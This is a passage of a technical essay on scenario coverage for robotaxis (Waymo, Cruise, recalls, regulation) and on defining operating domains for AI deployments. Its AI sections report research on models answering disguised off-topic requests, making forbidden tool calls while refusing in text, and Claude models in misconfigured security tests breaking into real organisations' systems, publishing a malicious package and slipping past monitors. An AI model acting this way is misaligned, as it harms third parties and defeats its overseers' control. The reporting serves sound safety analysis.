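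Regulators also had no agreed method to write into law. Li and colleagues describe research on testing automated driving as fragmented, with no unified approach to validation. The technology is also changing, and a test procedure designed around separate perception and planning modules would already be out of date for systems that use one AI model for the entire driving task. In October 2026, Japan proposed examining whether these systems need their own requirements, because it is hard to see how such a model reaches a decision or to reproduce its behaviour. The association of American motor vehicle administrators told NHTSA in comments on the draft that it prefers performance-based requirements to prescriptive ones, though it otherwise supported harmonised rules (AAMVA, 2026).

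The case for fixed tests rests mainly on the mutual recognition of approvals under the 1958 Agreement. A manufacturer can apply to one authority and sell in many countries, so if authorities differ on what is reasonable, manufacturers have an incentive to choose the most lenient. In January, Switzerland asked whether the draft's competence requirements for authorities also applied to those that only receive another country's approval. The British representative answered that they applied only to authorities that grant approvals. A receiving country may therefore have nobody able to check the coverage argument for vehicles on its roads.

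Assessors are also at a disadvantage because the manufacturer knows the system far better and chooses the criteria for judging it. A common set of tests would at least make results comparable and guarantee a minimum level of testing. China is moving in this direction, and its representative told the same January meeting that the national rules would build on the global draft with more detailed provisions. The resulting mandatory standard, GB 44721:2026, applies to new vehicle types from July 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

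Manufacturers can tune a vehicle to pass fixed tests, and a short public list of tests covers little of any ODD. But a required list of categories and tags would be easier to defend than a required percentage. It would stop manufacturers from raising their scores by leaving out rain, and they could still add categories for their own ODD. In September, WP.29's working party on automated vehicles set up a task force on exchanging scenario-relevant information, which could be used to build such a list.

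### What the draft guidance adds

A guidance document is meant to help authorities apply the rules consistently. In April 2026, the European Commission proposed text for it on how to judge combined coverage. According to the summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), assessors could consider the operating environment, the vehicle's behavioural abilities, the scenario categories, compliance with traffic rules, and how these four depend on one another. According to a footnote, none of the four can robustly document coverage alone.

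This would expose the gap in the first manufacturer's 100% coverage, because an assessor who asked about the operating environment would find no tags for weather or light. The proposal still doesn't specify how much rain is enough.

Assessors can also run confirmatory tests. Under another Commission proposal, in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), they would choose scenarios taking into account the system's design, its ODD and the claims in the safety case, and could use simulation. Such tests are better for checking whether a manufacturer's results can be reproduced than for finding rare failures. If a vehicle fails 1% of scenarios of a certain kind, an assessor who runs 50 of them at random has about a 40% chance of seeing a failure.

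The regulation requires an ADS to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. A July draft of the guidance, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, leaves manufacturers to explain how they determine and apply that standard. Manufacturers would therefore help define the safety benchmark as well as the measure of coverage.

The guidance will probably arrive after the regulation. WP.29 is due to vote on the guidance in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026). Manufacturers may be able to apply for approval about two months earlier. The regulation may also change. In September, the United Kingdom pointed out that some requirements have no matching assessment provision, and vice versa. It asked whether to keep, align, simplify or remove section 8, which contains the assessors' duty to check combined coverage. A working group has until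 January 2029 to propose amendments.

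## Checking the argument against driverless operation

Approval rules can require a coverage argument before a vehicle goes on sale, but only driving shows whether the argument was right. Most of the evidence so far comes from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, which has driven hundreds of millions of miles without a human driver and has published its scenario method and crash figures. Its cars crash far less often than human drivers on the same streets. But they have repeatedly mishandled familiar situations inside their ODD, including stopped school buses and closed freeway lanes, and the first fixes did not end either problem.

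### Where Waymo's scenarios came from

*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes tests that Waymo ran before it started driverless rides in San Francisco and central Phoenix. The tests cover only situations in which another road user does something surprising and the car must brake or swerve urgently. They leave out sensor failures and conflicts that the car itself starts.

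Engineers combined types of road user, positions, manoeuvres and road features, then removed the combinations that the ODD excluded or that could not lead to a conflict. They compared the list with police crash records, recordings of near-crashes and Waymo's own driving data, and added complications such as low sun or a parked lorry blocking the view. This produced more than 13,000 concrete scenarios in 35 groups, and 48% of them involved a pedestrian or cyclist. The scenarios aren't weighted by exposure, so the results can't be converted into a crash rate.

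All the tests run in simulation, but most use sensor data that Waymo recorded on a test track, so the software has to cope with realistic noise. Before each launch, engineers repeat about 70 scenarios on the track and check that the simulator predicts at least as many collisions as occur there. They can do this only with soft dummies of pedestrians and cyclists, so the check doesn't cover collisions with other vehicles.

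Waymo also checked the database against 419 road-test events in which a test driver had taken over and a simulation predicted a collision if the driver had not. The database had no match for 106 of them (25%), including 46 that involved vehicles leaving parking spaces or driveways in novel ways. Kusano and colleagues stress that the database already covered most of the events, and Waymo added scenarios for the rest. But 25% is a high share to miss for a database built from so many sources. They also write that the process converges on a representative set, but a single review can't show that. A second sample, taken after the additions, would show whether the unmatched share had fallen.

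### An attentive driver as the benchmark

To pass, the car has to do at least as well as a model of an unimpaired driver who is already looking at the danger. The model reacts as quickly as such a driver would, then tries braking, swerving left and swerving right, and only the best outcome counts. No human driver is always this attentive. In reconstructions of real fatal crashes, the model prevented 84% of the serious-injury risk. The car must have no more collisions and no more serious-injury events than the model in every group of scenarios, so good results with other vehicles can't make up for bad ones with cyclists.

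The benchmark leads engineers to concentrate on scenarios of medium difficulty, because cases that the model always passes or always fails can't distinguish a good driver from a bad one. But Li and colleagues found that autopilots can fail easier cases, and this focus could miss such failures. Waymo relies on other methods to find them, including hazard analysis and "simulated deployments", which replay large amounts of recorded driving with new software. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) presents collision avoidance testing as one programme among several, so the decision to release never depended on scenario coverage alone.

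Standard track tests would have been less informative. In *Challenges for the Evaluation of Automated Driving Systems*, Schnelle, Kusano and colleagues ran several of the hardest such tests for driver-assistance systems on a Waymo car. The car often slowed down so early that the intended conflict never arose. It still made no contact with anything after the team hid the dummies better, removed a junction from its map to keep its speed up, and shortened the gap in a cut-in from 7.5 to 3 metres.

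The attentive-driver benchmark tests how well a car reacts to a hazard, but not whether it should have been driving more slowly in the first place, for example past a school. In January 2026, a Waymo car in Santa Monica struck a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school at drop-off time, according to NHTSA, which opened an investigation. The child had minor injuries. Waymo's 2022 catalogue already included pedestrians stepping out from behind double-parked vehicles. The collision may not count as a failure under the benchmark if the model driver would also have hit the child. But the model seems to start from the car's own approach to the hazard, since Kusano and colleagues report that when new software slowed down earlier, the model began its evasive manoeuvre at a different time.

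### The crash record to June 2026

Waymo publishes crash comparisons on an online data hub. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The table compares their crashes with the number expected of human drivers over the same distance:

| Outcome | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
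|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

The counts are calculated from the differences and percentages that Waymo publishes, and the intervals treat the human rate as exact. The human figures come from police reports and traffic volumes in the same counties. They exclude freeways and give more weight to the areas where Waymo drives most. Analysts raised the injury figure because about a third of injury crashes are not reported to the police. They did not adjust the other two outcomes for underreporting, which probably makes the comparison slightly less favorable to Waymo. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed article, presented an earlier comparison at 56.7 million miles.

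The improvement varies by type of crash. Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions, while human drivers would have had about 404. It had 7 with pedestrians, compared with 93 for human drivers. The reduction was much smaller for rear-end crashes, from 169 to 88. The comparison does not account for fault, so the rear-end figures include crashes in which another driver hit a Waymo car from behind.

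Some outcomes are still too rare to judge. The difference between nine head-on crashes with an airbag deployment and the expected 13 could be due to chance. In Atlanta, Waymo reports a 100% reduction in serious-injury crashes, but human drivers would have had only about two over that distance, and a fleet with the same crash rate as theirs would have a 15% chance of having none. Deaths are the hardest to judge. At the US rate that Kalra and Paddock used, about three deaths would be expected in 271 million miles. Even with no deaths, that distance falls just short of the 275 million miles needed to show with 95% confidence that the fleet's death rate is no higher than the US rate.

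These results are strong evidence that Waymo's service has reduced injuries on city streets. They are much weaker evidence that its scenario catalogue is complete, because they reflect everything the company does, including its choice of routes, cautious driving style, sensors and remote staff. A fleet with a poor catalogue might have a similar record if it drove very cautiously. Waymo decides whether its cars are safe enough before release, through its safety case, and treats the crash data on the hub as a later check.

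The hub also omits illegal manoeuvres that hurt no one and crashes in which nobody touched the Waymo car, even if the car contributed to them. The miles come from many successive versions of the software, so a long record from older versions can obscure a new fault.

### The Cruise crash

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, and the impact threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres). California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

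Cruise recalled 950 vehicles and, in its recall report to NHTSA, blamed the collision-detection software, which could make a car pull over after a crash when it should have stayed where it was. Engineers who investigated the crash for Cruise found that the software had misclassified the impact as a side impact.

A catalogue such as the challenger framework can include a person thrown from the next lane as an object entering the car's path. But the worst part of the accident began after the impact, when a collision test would normally have ended with a fail. The missing category was therefore what the car does after a collision when someone may be underneath it. The expected response of clearing the lane was also wrong. It is sensible after a scrape with another car, but here the car did it and injured the person further.

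Cruise estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 to 100 million miles. By the "three times" rule, a developer would need to drive 30 to 300 million miles to be 95% sure of encountering one, far more than Cruise's driverless fleet had covered. A developer doing a hazard analysis could have found the problem much sooner by asking where a pedestrian might be after the car has hit them.

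### Stopped school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025 after a Waymo car in Atlanta drove around such a bus near children getting off. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the cause to a software release in August 2025. The software had long included a feature to avoid holding up priority vehicles, such as buses. The release changed how the software predicted other road users' behaviour, and in some cases it then classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on.

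School buses were clearly on Waymo's list of categories, since the cars were designed to stop for them. The fault was a conflict between two reasonable rules, and it appeared only after a change to a different part of the software. The recall report does not describe the tests that the August release had passed, so it is unclear whether they included a bus that stands long enough for the car to switch from waiting to proceeding. Collision avoidance testing would have missed the fault however good its coverage, because its criteria are collisions and serious injuries, and Waymo reports 12 citations for this behaviour but no collisions. A school bus test has to require that the car stay stopped until the signals are off.

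Waymo installed a fix on all 3,067 affected vehicles by 17 November 2025. In December, it said the fix was sufficient and refused a request from Texas authorities to suspend service around schools, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). On 12 January 2026, another Waymo car passed a bus that was picking up pupils in Austin. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the US accident investigators, describes a different failure. The car stopped correctly and sent a remote assistant in Michigan a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove on. A scenario catalogue would cover this case only if it included wrong answers from the remote assistant.

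In November 2026, NHTSA opened a query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to establish whether a software repair for school bus violations was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after the repair. The problem therefore continued, but the repair may still have had some effect. The fault had been on the road for about two months before the repair, while NHTSA's earlier investigation stayed open for almost a year after it, so far more than half of the incidents could have come after the repair even at an unchanged rate. Waymo says it has had no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). Judging the repair would require knowing how many stopped buses the cars met before and after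 it.

### Closed freeway lanes

The most consequential case of 2026 involved roadworks. In June, Waymo recalled more than 3,800 vehicles (Dent, 2026, *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways*) after some of its cars drove past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones (CBS News, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*).

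On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from the state's freeways and called its cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that three cars had entered an active construction closure on Highway 101, and another had tried to pass police who were slowing traffic on Highway 280. The DMV cited "recurring incursions" despite earlier corrective actions. Waymo replied that the Highway 101 incidents had caused no collisions or injuries, but it also suspended freeway driving elsewhere. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, counts the California halt as the company's second in the state that year.

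Later that month, Waymo issued two recalls covering all 4,488 of its vehicles, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). One was for entering closed freeway lanes and the other for failing to stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. Waymo was still developing a remedy for the closed-lane problem, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*.

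Closed lanes may not have been on Waymo's list before the first incidents, but they must have been after the June recall. The most likely explanation for what happened in November is therefore that the tests included too few variations. A closure can consist of cones, barriers, a parked lorry with a flashing arrow, or a sign that contradicts the car's map, and testing one layout many times reveals little about the others.

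In both the police-signal fault and the school-bus fault, the car stops correctly and then sets off too soon. The causes may differ, but a team that sorted failures by behaviour rather than by object would group the two together and also test how long the car waits at level crossings and for workers holding stop signs.

### Whether repairs hold

After a failure, the developer finds the cause, adds scenarios for it, changes the software, retests it and updates the fleet. The school-bus case shows how long this can take:

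| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| Mid-September 2025 | The August release reaches most of the fleet |
| 22 September | First known incident, found through monitoring of the fleet |
| October | Engineers notice a rising rate of incidents and identify the cause |
| 30 October | Waymo decides on an urgent repair |
| 5 to 17 November | Cars receive the repair after it passes validation |
| 2 December | Waymo decides to issue a recall |
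| 12 January 2026 | A car passes a bus after a remote assistant's error |
| 6 November 2026 | NHTSA opens its query into the repair |

Eight weeks passed between the first known incident and the last update. NHTSA put the fleet's driving at about two million miles a week, so the cars covered some 16 million miles in that time. Monitoring detected the rise before anyone was hurt, as a safety performance indicator should. Updating the whole fleet in 12 days is also much faster than recalling privately owned cars to a garage. For a company that owns its fleet, a recall may only document a repair already made. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), filed in May 2025, for example, covered only software older than the November 2024 release.

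Validation is the weak step because replaying the 30 recordings that revealed a fault can show only that the new software handles those 30. Suppose cars illegally passed one stopped bus in 200 before a repair. Showing at 95% confidence that the rate is now below one in 2,000 takes about 6,000 encounters without a violation, and they have to vary as much as real encounters do.

A repair can also break something else, as the August release did. Kusano and colleagues prefer a fixed set of scenarios partly because it lets engineers compare one release with the next, but the comparison can reveal a regression only in situations the set includes. With a heavy tail of rare causes, even a string of successful repairs may barely change the overall rate of surprises.

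### New cities, freeways and snow

Waymo adapted its existing scenario catalogue when it moved from the suburbs around Chandler, Arizona, to San Francisco and central Phoenix. Engineers kept the scenarios common to both areas, dropped those for roundabouts and faster roads, and added light-rail crossings. They then used driving data to find other differences. Pedestrians were eight to nine times as common in the new areas. In San Francisco, the cars were 50 times as likely to meet a crowd of more than 20 people, so the team staged pedestrians breaking out of a group into the road. It also added scenarios in which a scooter rider suddenly leaves a crossing and a person jumps from the back of a delivery lorry. Because the new ODD included light fog, engineers repeated the entire evaluation with simulated fog.

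This is a reasonable way to justify an expansion, because every addition follows from a measured difference. It works best for things that become more common in the new area. Rare events, such as an overnight lane closure, may hardly appear in the data engineers collect beforehand.

Freeways were a larger step, since the 2022 tests and the published crash comparison both exclude them. Waymo became the first company to offer the US public driverless freeway rides, according to eWeek's *Waymo Becomes First to Offer Fully Driverless Freeway Rides*. By November 2026, it had opened freeways in five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). A good record on city streets was weak evidence of how the cars would handle closed ramps, and the DMV imposed its ban despite that record.

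Waymo's *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain* (2026) states that California had approved all types of road, all speed limits, any time of day, and all rain and fog. It excludes driverless operation only where there is "widespread" snow or ice on the road, and it doesn't define "widespread" numerically. In it, Waymo promises thorough validation before driverless operation in any new area but gives no coverage measure or target. Waymo can also restrict its cars to part of the approved domain at any time, which is how it withdrew from freeways outside California without needing a new approval.

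The existing crash record would not help with a move into snow. Waymo notes that its cities have no appreciable snowfall, so neither its own figures nor the human benchmark covers driving in snow. The company would start with no driverless miles in those conditions and would have to build that part of the catalogue from test drives with a person at the wheel.

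## Describing AI deployment configurations as an operating domain

Waymo can describe its California-approved domain in a few lines because roads, speeds and weather have familiar names and units. Developers of AI models have no such vocabulary. They first have to decide which conditions matter, and whether a model that people use for almost anything can have a limited domain.

### Khlaaf's proposal

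In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) proposed extending the ODD from vehicles to AI systems in general. The security firm Trail of Bits published the paper in March 2023, when GPT-3 and Stable Diffusion were typical examples of general models.

Her argument starts from how people audit AI. Most audits examine a model's general properties without specifying where it will run. For a general model, the number of possible applications then makes the risks intractable. Khlaaf compares this with aviation, where authorities certify a particular aircraft design against specific requirements and nobody has a procedure for approving "generic" vehicles of every kind. She considers it unproductive to insist on solving the problem of all conceivable tasks first. Assessors should take one intended use at a time and describe it under five headings:

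- Application: the field of use, with 17 examples such as health, law and finance.
- Users and agents: everyone involved, from end users and human reviewers to the people whose data the system processes.
- Vector: the part of the system through which a hazard arises, such as training data, source code or an interface.
- Protected characteristics: race, age, disability and others.
- Assets: data, computing resources, money and staff.

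Assessors ask what could go wrong in each combination. One of Khlaaf's examples is a skin-cancer classifier used on patients whose skin is not white. The application is health, the vector is training data and the protected characteristic is race. The hazard is that the classifier misses cancers because its training images under-represent these patients.

The headings help assessors find hazards, but they don't yet define a boundary. A vehicle's ODD separates permitted conditions from excluded ones, whereas several of Khlaaf's categories identify who or what might be harmed. A public clinic can hardly exclude patients with dark skin the way a carmaker can exclude snow. The taxonomy also has no separate headings for operator prompts, tool permissions or memory, which matter much more now that models act as agents. Khlaaf leaves the likelihood of each hazard outside the paper's scope, so an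 assessor still needs another source for estimates of exposure.

### Whether a general-purpose model has a domain

Specialised AI systems have natural limits. A classifier that looks for faulty welds in photographs, for example, depends on the type of weld, the camera and the lighting. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on railway applications, argues that all AI applications would benefit from an ODD, partly because an ODD lets engineers work out what data they need to detect when the system has left it.

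A general-purpose language model has no obvious limits of this kind. In one afternoon, the same person may ask it to translate a letter, repair a spreadsheet and explain a rash. A developer that permitted only the uses it had assessed would forbid most of what customers pay for, including uses nobody thought of before release. The aviation comparison doesn't fully answer this objection, because an airliner's function stays the same, while a user can seek medical advice from a translation tool just by typing a question.

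The objection is convincing for the model but not for most of its deployments. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) distinguishes general-purpose agents, with broad tools for open-ended tasks, from domain-specific agents, with a fixed scope and only the tools they need for it. An airline's customer-service assistant has a fixed scope even though the model behind it does not. *Responsible AI for General-Purpose Systems* (2026) likewise proposes modeling requirements for each application or domain. On this view, the ODD describes a deployment configuration, so the model's developer doesn't need to write an ODD that covers every use.

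Some deployed assistants are general too, and limiting their actions is more practical than limiting their topics. The position paper *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes an "autonomy envelope" with three parts: how independently the agent may act, which tools and actions it may use, and how long it may continue before a checkpoint. An office assistant could then discuss any subject but send an email only after its user approves it.

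Bensalem and colleagues also add governance (who has authorised what) and social context (matters such as privacy) to the physical conditions of a conventional ODD. In their example, a care-home robot must stay out of a room during a clinical procedure, although nothing physically prevents it from entering.

### A sample domain for an airline's assistant

For the airline assistant, a domain statement might read:

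| Attribute | Inside the domain | Who controls it | Check while running | Response outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | One named version with one set of fine-tuned weights | Developer and operator | Exact | Switch to the last approved version |
| Operator prompt | The approved text, word for word | Operator | Exact | Do not start |
| Tools and permissions | View and change the signed-in customer's bookings; refund up to €300 | Operator | Exact | Block the call; pass larger refunds to staff |
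| Retrieval sources | The airline's own fare and baggage rules, updated within 24 hours | Operator | Exact for source and date, not for accuracy | Give no fare advice |
| Memory | This customer's complaints from the past year; no payment details | Operator, with content from the user | Exact for age, approximate for content | Ignore and delete the entry |
| Language | English, German or Spanish | User | Approximate | Pass to staff |
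| Request | Bookings, refunds and baggage | User | Approximate | Refuse |
| Pasted text and attachments | Information only, never instructions | User or a third party | Weak | Switch off refunds; pass to staff |

Anything the table omits, such as voice calls, should count as excluded. The limit on one condition can also depend on another, as with rain and speed for the motorway system. For example, if the airline has tested refunds only in English and German, the refund tool should be off in Spanish conversations.

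Control over the configuration is more divided than control over a car. Neumann and Singh describe AI systems as supply chains in which components from several parties adapt a foundation model's behaviour. The developer can withdraw a model version but may never learn that the airline has raised its refund limit. The airline knows its limit but not how the developer trained the model. The airline is therefore the natural owner of the domain statement, but it needs the developer to disclose the conditions in which the model was tested.

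Most of the attributes that the operator controls are easy to check, which is an advantage over road traffic. No carmaker can keep rain within 10 mm/h, but an airline can write software that loads only the approved prompt and rejects any refund above €300. What users and third parties type or attach is harder to check. Software can estimate the language of a message quite reliably, but it takes judgement to decide whether a request really concerns a booking or whether an attached email contains hidden instructions, and the operator often leaves that to the model itself.

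### How often models leave their assigned job

Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025), in *OffTopicEval*, measured how well models make that judgement. They wrote system prompts for 21 jobs, including a banking helper and a medical scheduler. Each prompt lists what the agent should handle and what it must refuse, and includes a stock reply for requests outside its scope. In each language, every agent received 50 suitable questions and 3,351 factual exam questions unrelated to its job. Another model then rewrote the exam questions to look like part of the job without changing their answers. A medical scheduler might receive an algebra problem rewritten as a question about appointments.

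The team tested 20 models with downloadable weights in English, Chinese and Hindi, and six closed models in English. These are some of the English results:

| Model | Suitable questions accepted | Off-topic questions refused | Disguised questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% | 99.2% |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% | 63.4% |
| Qwen-3 (235B) | 99.1% | 99.3% | 28.7% |
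| Llama-3.3 (70B) | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.9% | 7.9% | 78.0% |

All six models would score almost perfectly on a test that used only suitable questions, because they differ only on questions outside the domain. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused most disguised questions but answered almost all the undisguised ones. Like the autopilots that Li and colleagues tested, it failed cases that should have been easier than those it passed.

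Newer models have since replaced all of these, and the best two already refused at least 95% of both kinds of question. The variation between jobs may be a more lasting concern. Llama-3.3 refused 69% of disguised questions as an assistant for a human-resources department, compared with an average of 4% across all 21 jobs. A developer that tested only this assistant would have greatly overestimated how often the model refuses disguised questions in other jobs.

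The human-resources assistant also became worse at detecting the limits of its domain once it was outside them. After it had answered one disguised question, its refusal rate for further disguised questions fell from 69% to 3%. An operator that discovers such an answer should therefore start a new conversation.

Answering an exam question does no harm in itself. Lei and colleagues treat it as a sign that the operator has lost control of the agent, but a model might answer harmless off-topic questions and still refuse dangerous ones. The results are better evidence about whether a prompt can enforce a boundary than about how often crossing that boundary would cause harm.

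The researchers tried a simple remedy, with mixed results. After each question, they added an instruction telling the model to forget the text above and focus on the system prompt. Llama-3.3 then refused 85% of disguised questions and still accepted 98% of suitable ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's refusals of disguised questions also rose, from 37% to 94%, but its acceptance of suitable questions fell from 97% to 57%. At Gemini's rates, an airline that receives 10,000 suitable questions a day would refuse about 4,300 instead of 330.

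### Refusing in words and acting through tools

The airline's assistant can also do harm without writing anything objectionable, because it can look up and change bookings. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested whether models that refuse a harmful request in text also refrain from carrying it out. They gave six models mock tools in six regulated fields: pharmaceuticals, finance, education, employment, law and computer infrastructure. Each field had seven scenarios with forbidden requests and two with legitimate ones. Some of the forbidden requests used known tricks for getting round safety training.

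The researchers also varied the system prompt. One version was neutral, one added three sentences telling the model to check that each action was authorised, and one encouraged it to use tools freely. With repetitions and other variations, this produced 17,420 usable results. The table gives the share of forbidden requests in which the model attempted no forbidden tool call. The last two columns are for the neutral prompt:

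| Model | Neutral prompt | Safety instructions | Encouraged to use tools | Employment | Infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80% | 95% | 74% | 98% | 49% |
| GPT-5.2 | 31% | 73% | 16% | 48% | 38% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33% | 57% | 24% | 50% | 17% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21% | 38% | 50% | 33% | 5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30% | 64% | 25% | 57% | 7% |
| GLM-4.7 | 23% | 60% | 15% | 51% | 11% |

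The rate averaged 56% in employment and 20% in education across the six models. An operator can't assume that a model that is safe with personnel files will also be safe with student records.

In 219 cases, about 5% of the total, a model attempted a forbidden call but refused in its final message, even with the safety instructions. Almost half of these cases were in law, where confidentiality language readily triggers a written refusal. When the prompt encouraged GPT-5.2 to use tools, 79% of its refusals came with a forbidden call. A tester who read only the replies would have recorded these cases as passes.

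Some of these cases are less contradictory than they sound because Cartagena and Teixeira scored the model's final message, which came after all tool calls had ended. A model may have opened a file, seen that it was confidential and then declined to pass it on. That is better than disclosing the contents, but the model still opened a file it had no right to see.

The differences between models also partly reflect how often they use tools. With the neutral prompt, Claude made no tool call in 74% of cases. Among cases with at least one call, the six models' safe rates ranged only from 11% to 24%. Similarly, DeepSeek's odd improvement when encouraged to use tools came from making fewer calls of any kind.

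These results are a good reason to include the exact operator prompt in the domain statement. Ryan and McDermid (2024) note in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?* that descriptions of an operating domain rest on human understanding of variations and expected limits. Most people would list rain as a condition that affects a car, but fewer would guess that three sentences in a prompt could raise GPT-5.2's safe rate from 31% to 73%.

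### When the assumed domain is wrong

An exact description of the operating domain is of little use if the real configuration differs from it. Anthropic found such a mismatch in cybersecurity tests built by Irregular, an outside partner. In each test, a Claude model had to break into a fictional target and find a hidden piece of information. According to the prompt, the model was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

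Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. In September, it disclosed a fourth incident, bringing the number of runs involved to seven.

The models reacted differently to signs that they had left the simulation. Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target. It wrote in its reasoning that the site was real, but went on to download and alter user records. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software repository, and 15 real systems installed it. In its reasoning, it kept describing the internet as simulated. An internal research model stopped when it concluded that its target was real, but it continued the attack in most replays from that point.

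In July, Anthropic attributed the incidents mainly to faulty operations. By September it had concluded that the models were also at fault, because they discounted evidence about their surroundings and pursued the task recklessly. The two explanations are compatible, since the misconfiguration put the models outside their assumed domain and most of them did not stop as evidence of this accumulated.

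Anthropic then replayed parts of the Opus 4.7 run with extra information. Without it, the model engaged with the real site in about 69% of replays. Adding a record showing that the company had existed for years barely changed the rate, to 67%. A banner on the site forbidding access reduced it to 23%, and a note from the operator prohibiting access reduced it to zero. None of the original prompts had specified which systems the model was allowed to attack. For this model, a clear limit on its authority worked much better than facts about its surroundings. Mythos 5 was harder to stop. More realistic surroundings barely changed its behaviour, and it stopped only when it had unambiguous evidence that it was on the real internet.

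A short program that tried to reach an outside website before each test could have detected the open connection. This is far more dependable than asking the model to work out where it is. A monitor that relies on the model's account has the same weakness as asking the model. One of Anthropic's existing monitors flagged about 1% of the actions in the Mythos 5 transcript with the model's reasoning included, and about 50% with it removed.

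The domain statement has to specify what the model may do with an internet connection as well as whether it has one. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute in which Mythos 5 had internet access by design and still took unauthorised actions, so correcting the statement about internet access would not have been enough.

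### What replaces the safe stop

A vehicle that leaves its ODD can slow down, ask a person to take over or stop in a safe place. Bensalem and colleagues adapt these options for AI agents: restricting the plan, handing over to a human or entering a "minimal risk condition", the automotive term for a stable state such as being stopped on the hard shoulder. The equivalents for the airline's assistant are losing access to a tool, escalating to staff and refusing.

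*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recommends that agents in high-stakes settings ask for clarification or abstain rather than make a confident error. Refusing is quick and usually does little harm, but refusing halfway through a task can leave things worse than finishing or never starting. If the assistant has cancelled a passenger's old flight and then declines to book the new one, the passenger has no seat and may not find out until they reach the airport. The operator therefore has to define a safe state for each task, such as keeping the old booking until the new one is confirmed.

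Refusal also depends on the model judging that it has reached a limit, whereas separate software can cut off tool access without relying on that judgement. When Cartagena and Teixeira blocked forbidden calls and removed personal data from the tools' output, the share of cases in which a model disclosed such data fell by 6 to 31 percentage points under the neutral prompt. The models attempted forbidden calls about as often as before, so the improvement came from the enforcement.

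Blocking a single call may not stop a model from trying again. In a few replays with a filter that denies dangerous actions, Mythos 5 often tried similar actions after a block, and the filter blocked those too. In Anthropic's coding product, the same filter prompts the user for instructions after three denials in a row. An airline could use a similar limit to end the session and alert staff.

Escalation works only if someone competent is available and has the right information. Waymo's remote assistant wrongly told a car that it was not facing a school bus with active signals, and an airline employee with a long queue could similarly approve a fraudulent refund. Overnight there may be nobody to ask, so the AI assistant also needs a default, such as recording the request and leaving the booking unchanged.

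The operator has to test these fallbacks too. In Anthropic's fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable, so it could not complete the task. It tried to abort, but the command failed because of another misconfiguration. It tried to give up seven more times during the run, and between those attempts it broke into an unrelated third party's system.

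## Applying the coverage measures and arguments to AI configurations

The airline's domain statement describes a single deployment, but the developer of the underlying model may have thousands of business customers, each with its own configuration, and needs evidence that holds for all of them. The coverage measures for automated driving address a similar problem, but some of them rely on facts about traffic that have no counterpart in AI. Nobody appears to have tried the whole set of measures on AI configurations. The conclusions below are therefore inferences from experiments that each address part of the question and from a worked example with invented numbers.

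### An example with seven factors

Suppose the developer describes every configuration by seven factors:

| Factor | Number of values | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of operator prompt | 20 | Airline service, legal research, tutoring |
| Set of tools | 12 | None; search; search and payments |
| Retrieval source | 10 | None; company rules; the open web |
| Language | 6 | English, German, Spanish |
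| Memory | 4 | None; this conversation; the past year; shared among staff |
| Fine-tuning | 3 | None; on tone; on old transcripts |
| Permission to act | 3 | Read only; act after approval; act alone |

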